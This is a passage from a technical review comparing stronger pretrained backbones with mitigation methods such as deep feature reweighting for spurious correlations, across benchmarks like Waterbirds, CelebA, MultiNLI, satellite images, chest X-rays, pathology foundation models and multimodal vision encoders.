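| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84.6% | 19% | 20.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.4% | 29% | 26.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 21% | 41.6% |

The formula works well for the two transformers but badly for the ResNet-50, and the two close matches could be luck. It predicts that a model with the best DFR score of Izmailov and colleagues, 92.2%, would score 52% with an ordinary head, close to the 51% that their best model reached. The formula may fit CelebA better than Waterbirds because CelebA has 162,770 training images, enough for a head to learn accurately how well gender predicts hair color.

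If the formula is roughly right, a backbone would have to reach 98.5% with a balanced head before an ordinary head classified 90% of blond men correctly. That may never happen, because people disagree about who counts as blond and some portraits will stay ambiguous no matter how good the features are. A balanced head avoids the problem by lowering the threshold for men. The claim that a good backbone is enough therefore looks wrong on CelebA, and Mehta and colleagues tested it only on Waterbirds.

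### What would make the comparison fair

Most of these comparisons give one side information that the other lacks, so Rammohan and colleagues list DFR separately from methods that don't need group labels. Mehta and colleagues train their ordinary probes without group labels but use the labels to choose among the nine settings. Using group labels for this choice can matter a lot, as it did for Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50.

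Mitigation methods that need no group labels can still do well. Ye and colleagues list results for five of them on a ResNet-50, including their own. WGA ranges from 71.4% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. So the gains from mitigation on CelebA don't come only from having group labels. The choice of method still matters, since the worst of the five did slightly worse than ERM on Waterbirds.

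Evidential Alignment uses no group labels, but it still relies on extra information. It fits its head to half of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set used to fit an ordinary probe. With only a tenth of the validation set, about 120 images, it got 83.0% instead of 92.2%.

The same issue affects the comparison between methods in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. DFR and balanced subsampling both fit a linear head to equally many images from each group, but DFR scores 18 points higher on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50. DFR averages ten heads instead of using one, but it also fits them to held-out images, where the smallest group has 177 images, compared with 56 in the training set. On CelebA, the held-out set has only 81 blond men, compared with 1,387 in the training set. This may be why Group DRO, which uses the training set, beats DFR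 on CelebA with the three backbones that were never trained on the task.

The size of each range also depends on which backbones or methods it includes. Adding AlexNet would make the backbone look more important, and adding a method that fails would do the same for mitigation. On Spurious ImageNet, extra pretraining data helped five times as much as SpuFix, but SpuFix is only one lightweight correction. Results can also vary widely for the same method. AFR on a ResNet-50 gets 82.0% on CelebA in published results but 43.4% in the 2026 experiments, where the backbone had a simpler training recipe.

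The largest DINOv2 model needs about 304 billion arithmetic operations per image, and the smallest needs about 6 billion. DFR adds no computation when classifying an image, since it only replaces the weights of the head. On Waterbirds, the small model can reach 90.4% with DFR and some group labels, while the large one can reach 92.8% with no group labels but about 50 times the computation. If group labels are easy to collect, the small model with DFR is the better choice. If nobody knows what the shortcut is, DFR isn't an option and the larger backbone is worth trying.

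For classifiers trained on Spawrious, a newer backbone of similar size can match the average accuracy of an older one trained with a mitigation method. In results that Rammohan and colleagues collected, ResNet-50s trained with four mitigation methods had average accuracies of 74.9% to 80.4% on the one-to-one test, compared with 71.3% for ERM. The smallest DINOv2 model, with an ordinary probe, got 80.5%. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the worst group improved as much.

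### Using both

A better backbone and a mitigation method can be used together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the combination on WILDS-FMoW, a benchmark of satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, so a classifier has to handle newer images. The groups are regions of the world, and the classifier also has to do well in every region, including those with few training images.

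One study compared ResNet-50s trained from scratch with three alternatives: a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with its head retrained by deep feature reweighting (DFR), and a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50 with DFR. Pretraining and DFR each gave some effective robustness, measured with worst-group accuracy, and combining them gave the most.

There was little overlap between the test images that pretraining corrected and those that DFR corrected. The researchers repeated the experiment 64 times and counted an image as corrected if the baseline usually misclassified it and the new model usually classified it correctly. Combining pretraining with DFR corrected most of the images in both sets. If the two methods had just fixed the easiest mistakes, the sets would have overlapped much more.

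This is good evidence that pretraining and DFR can complement each other, but the benchmark favors that result because pretraining should help with the newer images and DFR with the neglected regions. Waterbirds has no comparable gap between training and test images, and there the gains from a larger backbone and from DFR overlap much more. The experiment also compares backbones with and without pretraining, while most people are choosing between two pretrained ones.

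Combining a better backbone with a mitigation method usually works best, even when their gains overlap. In the DINOv2 experiments, the large model with DFR scored highest of the four combinations on every dataset except cats and dogs, where balancing could not help.

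## Do the findings hold on other benchmarks and kinds of data?

The findings hold only in part. On satellite images and sentence pairs, backbones with higher average accuracy also do better on the worst-performing group once the head is retrained. This pattern does not hold on chest X-rays. In pathology, backbones that detect tumors almost equally well differ greatly in how strongly their features reflect the hospital that supplied the sample.

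### Is Waterbirds a fair test of a backbone?

Many of the species in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-21k, so a backbone pretrained on that dataset has already learned to tell them apart. Partly for this reason, Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning.

Because of the overlap, the backbone ranking may not carry over to classes that the pretraining data lacks. The scores still apply to bird classification, where a backbone pretrained on birds is the better choice. The overlap also makes pretraining datasets harder to compare. ImageNet-21k raised ViT-B/16's base WGA by 45 points on Waterbirds but by only 6 on the gray-hair task, where there was also less room to improve.

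Waterbirds images are also composites, so a model might fail because a picture looks unnatural and not because the background misleads it. *SpurLens* raises this worry about multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. It still tests three models from 2024 on Waterbirds, with a prompt that lists which birds count as waterbirds.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
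|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

Qwen2-VL does 32 points worse on landbirds when the background is water. Compositing alone can't explain this gap, because every image is a composite. The background evidently affects even models that never trained on the Waterbirds training set.

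CelebA is less informative for such models. Qwen2-VL recognized 96.6% of blond men as blond, the group on which fine-tuned classifiers usually fail. It was least accurate on women who are not blond, at 74.8%. In many of the portraits where its answer differed from the label, the hair color is ambiguous even to people. Its WGA on CelebA may therefore depend more on where it separates blond from not blond than on any reliance on gender.

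### Three requirements for a benchmark

The best mitigation method can also differ between benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the scores Yang and colleagues published for each method. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++. Across methods, WGA on these two datasets was negatively correlated, and even between Waterbirds and CelebA the positive correlation was only mild. Some of this may be noise, because the standard deviation between methods on NICO++ was 5.8 points, or about three images in a group of 50.

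Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should meet three requirements:

- ERM failure: a classifier trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- Discriminative power: different mitigation methods should get different scores. They measure the standard deviation of WGA across methods.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

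The last requirement needs a definition of "similar", so they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model) ].

Both probabilities are for the worst group's test images. The reweighted model is the same network, trained with more weight on images from small groups. A high K means reweighting helps a lot, so the shortcut was a major source of difficulty. If K is near zero, the group is probably hard for some other reason. To check K, Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

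They then measured how strongly scores correlated between each pair of benchmarks, and whether the correlation weakened as the difference in K grew. The last column of the table shows how steeply it weakened, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
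| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes to study backgrounds, fails all three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a control. Its photographs come from Asia and Europe, and the continent is too hard to recognize to serve as a shortcut, so the benchmark's failure suggests that the test works.

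Waterbirds passes, but its top score for convergent validity is less impressive than it looks. Citybirds, which Bell and colleagues built, is a copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds and has the same K, so the two benchmarks would naturally agree. The cutoffs are also loose, since MetaShift passes on discriminative power with a spread less than one point wider than ImageNetBG's. The best method on Waterbirds changed from DFR to LISA when Bell and colleagues ran the experiments themselves.

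For a new dataset, they suggest choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. On five of eight datasets, this did at least as well as choosing by either of two averages over benchmarks. But it never beat Group DRO, the best method on average over all the benchmarks, by more than about 2 points. On MetaShift it did almost 8 points worse than the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks.

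The study doesn't test whether benchmarks rank backbones consistently, because every image result comes from a ResNet-50 and every text result from BERT. It also doesn't cover Spurious ImageNet, which has a separate problem because four classifiers helped to select its photographs. The three requirements still make sense for comparing backbones, but they would have to be checked again for each one, since K depends on the model. For example, Waterbirds clearly produces ERM failure in a ResNet-50, but the largest DINOv2 model reaches 92.8% worst-group accuracy with an ordinary probe, which leaves little failure to measure.

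Backbone rankings can disagree too, since DINOv2 with an ordinary head did well on Waterbirds and badly on CelebA.

### Satellite images and chest X-rays

Satellite images and X-rays look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so a backbone can't succeed on them just by recognizing familiar classes. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 40 models on each kind of image. Fine-tuning improved the DFR score of every backbone they compared, which was not the case on Waterbirds.

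Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with DFR on the satellite dataset, FMOW. The classifier chooses among 62 types of building or land use, and WGA is its lowest accuracy across five world regions. Europe supplies 45% of the training images, while Africa and Oceania supply about 2% each. The aim is to make the classifier work in every region, not to make it ignore the region.

Average accuracy predicted WGA well on FMOW, both before and after DFR. DFR raised a ResNet-50's WGA from 31.4% to 41.6%. ConvNeXt Small reached 50.6% with DFR, above the best published result at the time, 47.6%. Switching from the ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt Small therefore added 9 points, about as much as applying DFR to the ResNet-50.

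DFR's gain comes partly from balancing regions and partly from adapting the new head to newer images. The held-out images used to train that head come from the same years as the test images, unlike the original training images. This probably explains why FMOW was the only dataset on which DFR improved the best Group DRO models.

The training recipe mattered as much as the backbone here. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, lowered the ResNet-50's DFR WGA from 42% to 30%. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending makes such detailed images too hard to learn from.

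The task in the X-ray dataset, CXR-14, is to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Most of the positive images show a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier that relies on drains will detect pneumothorax in patients already being treated but miss it in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

About 95% of the training images are negative, so Izmailov and colleagues used AUC instead of accuracy. The worst-group score is the lower of two AUCs, one for distinguishing healthy patients from sick patients with a drain and one for distinguishing healthy patients from sick patients without a drain. With a DenseNet-121, retraining the head raised this score only from 68.8% to 71.6%. Across the 40 models, average AUC predicted the worst-group score fairly well before retraining but not afterwards.

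DFR can't work as intended on this dataset because there are no known images of healthy patients with a drain, so nobody can build a balanced set in which the drain doesn't predict the disease. Izmailov and colleagues instead fitted the new head to the full, unbalanced set of held-out images, which included 10,714 negative images and only 204 of sick patients without a drain. They also point out that relying on the drain doesn't necessarily hurt the other groups here, and that the original heads may already weight the features well.

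The X-ray result is therefore weak evidence against the link between accuracy and good features. It does show that DFR WGA is not a usable measure of a backbone when the data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut in one direction, which is probably common in medicine.

### Pairs of sentences

In MultiNLI, a model classifies the relation between two sentences as one of three types. It can use negation as a shortcut, because 76% of the training pairs with a negation are contradictions. Izmailov and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT with two sizes of DeBERTa, a later language model.

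| Model | Average accuracy | Base WGA | DFR WGA | DFR WGA, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 37.4% |
| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% | 34.4% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 58.5% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 61.8% |

After fine-tuning, the models rank in the same order on all three scores. Switching from BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Base raised worst-group accuracy after deep feature reweighting (DFR) by 8.5 points, while switching to BERT-Large raised it by only 2.8. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the DeBERTa models could take longer inputs.

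Guessing would get 33% on this task, so the frozen scores mean that BERT's frozen features are almost useless for the worst group, unlike on Waterbirds. The model has to learn most of what it needs during fine-tuning. Pretraining still matters a great deal. BERT-Base reached a DFR WGA of only 45.4% from random weights, compared with 72.0% after pretraining on multilingual Wikipedia and 73.8% after pretraining on English Wikipedia and books. As with the ResNet-50s pretrained with different objectives, whether the model was pretrained at all mattered much more than the kind of pretraining.

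These results are good evidence that stronger backbones help the worst group in text as well as in images, but weaker evidence that these backbones rely less on shortcuts. MultiNLI's K is slightly negative, so the pairs in its worst group seem to be hard for reasons other than the negation shortcut. DeBERTa may do better on these pairs because it represents sentence meaning more accurately.

### Hospital signatures in tissue samples

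In pathology, the spurious feature is often the hospital. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue slightly differently, and the differences show up in the images. If one hospital contributes mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, a classifier can use stain color instead of cell shape.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 pathology foundation models, which are backbones pretrained on microscope images of tissue. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centers. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, the hospital an image came from could be predicted from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy.

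A feature can be readable without dominating, so PathoROB also measures which signal is stronger. For each small image, or patch, it finds the most similar patches in the backbone's features and counts two kinds of neighbor:

robustness index = A / (A + B),

where A is the number of neighbors with the same biology from a different hospital, and B is the number with different biology from the same hospital. Neighbors that match on both or on neither don't count. If the patches have 300 neighbors of the first kind and 100 of the second, the index is 0.75. An index of 1 would mean that biology always wins.

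An earlier version of the index divided the number of neighbors from the same class by the number from the same hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) applied it to ten models, and only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Newer versions of a model didn't always score higher. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the original Phikon's 0.84.

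*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of training data. According to BIFOLD, larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models trained on both images and text. The advantage of image-text models is surprising, because in ordinary photographs they retained the most information about the camera. The difference may arise because text about tissue describes the disease and rarely the scanner, though that is a guess.

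Other work is less encouraging about scale. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts* (2026), which used 384 slide images of breast cancer, found that robustness to different scanners did not depend simply on data, model size or model age. Image-text models again seemed to have an advantage, but they weren't among the best on supervised tasks. More data may improve a backbone's rank without making it safe, since Kömen and colleagues found deficits in all 20 models.

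These deficits lead to wrong diagnoses. BIFOLD describes a case in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. De Jong and colleagues examined which training images caused such errors in a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar patches. The breast and colon cancer data each came from five hospitals, so about 20% of the misleading patches should come from the patient's own hospital by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading patches did.

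In PathoROB, more robust backbones and corrections applied after training considerably reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Some errors remained even when the researchers both standardized the stain colors and corrected the features for hospital differences.

The robustness index also has flaws. It counts a patch's neighbors only if they show the same biology but come from another hospital, or show different biology but come from the same hospital. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that on Camelyon, a tumor-detection dataset, only 10% to 46% of patches had any such neighbors, so the index scored different backbones on different patches. Their alternative searches outward from every patch until it finds five neighbors of each kind, then compares the average distances. A positive margin means that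 the neighbors with the same biology are closer on average.

The table shows seven of the 21 backbones they tested on Camelyon. The accuracies come from classifying each patch by its nearest neighbors.

| Backbone | Tumor accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Median margin | Patches with margin of zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
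| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B, ordinary photographs | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L detect tumors equally well, but hospital outweighs biology for 22.5% of patches with CONCH and for nearly all of them with Hibou-L. Across the 20 pathology backbones, the margin correlated only moderately with tumor accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.56) and much more strongly with hospital accuracy (−0.94). Choosing a pathology backbone by its accuracy on the medical task is therefore risky.

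This doesn't contradict the strong link between average accuracy and DFR WGA on Waterbirds, because all of these backbones would probably do well with a balanced head. The margin measures which signal dominates, which matters more for an ordinary head. Grisi and colleagues found that backbones with higher margins lost less accuracy when the training data for a linear probe contained a hospital shortcut.

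DINOv2-B was not pretrained on a dedicated set of tissue images, yet its median margin is higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology backbones. It is also the worst of the 21 backbones at detecting tumors. Pretraining on tissue seems to strengthen the biological signal and, in many cases, the hospital signal even more.

The rankings were stable across three datasets, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which came seventh on Camelyon and first on the other two. Midnight-12k was pretrained only on images from TCGA, a large public cancer collection that also supplied one of the two datasets where it came first. This overlap may have given it the same kind of advantage that pretraining on ImageNet-21k gives on Waterbirds.

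Further training can narrow the gaps between backbones. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the robustness index of every backbone tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. The scores converged at around 0.9, and the features still separated the biological classes almost as well as before.

### The vision encoder inside a multimodal model

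A multimodal language model also has a backbone, usually called its vision encoder, which turns the image into features for the language model. *SpurLens* tested whether the encoder or the language model causes the reliance on shortcuts.

One experiment tested Qwen2-VL on 15 ImageNet classes with strong shortcuts. For each class, a linear classifier was trained to predict whether an image belonged to the class from the encoder's features, averaged over all patches. The training data excluded the 50 images with the strongest shortcut cues and the 50 with the weakest. On average, the classifiers recognized the object 8.2 percentage points more often in the images with strong cues than in those with weak cues. When the full Qwen2-VL model was asked whether it saw the object, the gap was 5.8 points.

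The paper describes the encoder as "largely" responsible in one place and "partially" responsible in another, and the evidence fits "partially" better. The two gaps are similar in size, but the classifiers' gap changed with the number of training images and the share of those images that showed other classes, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Across the 15 classes, the correlation between the two gaps was only 0.25. Noise probably weakened the correlation somewhat, since even random orderings of the images produced gaps of several points in individual classes.

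The linear classifiers also had their own heads, trained on images in which the cue still accompanied the object, so some of their gap may come from the heads rather than the encoder's features. Training the heads on balanced images, as DFR does, would help separate the two sources.

Other experiments suggest that both the vision encoder and the language model contribute. Warning Qwen2-VL about the specific cue didn't shrink its gap, which is consistent with a problem in the visual features. But the model also reported seeing the object in 6.6% of completely black images, which suggests a problem in the language model because those images contain no visual features that could be confused with the object.

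Qwen3.5, released in 2026, doesn't clearly do better than the older Qwen2-VL. Its gap was larger on the 15 classes (9.7 points against 5.9, using the strongest cue found for each model) but smaller on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes (10.5 against 15.2). The researchers caution against using these gaps to rank models.
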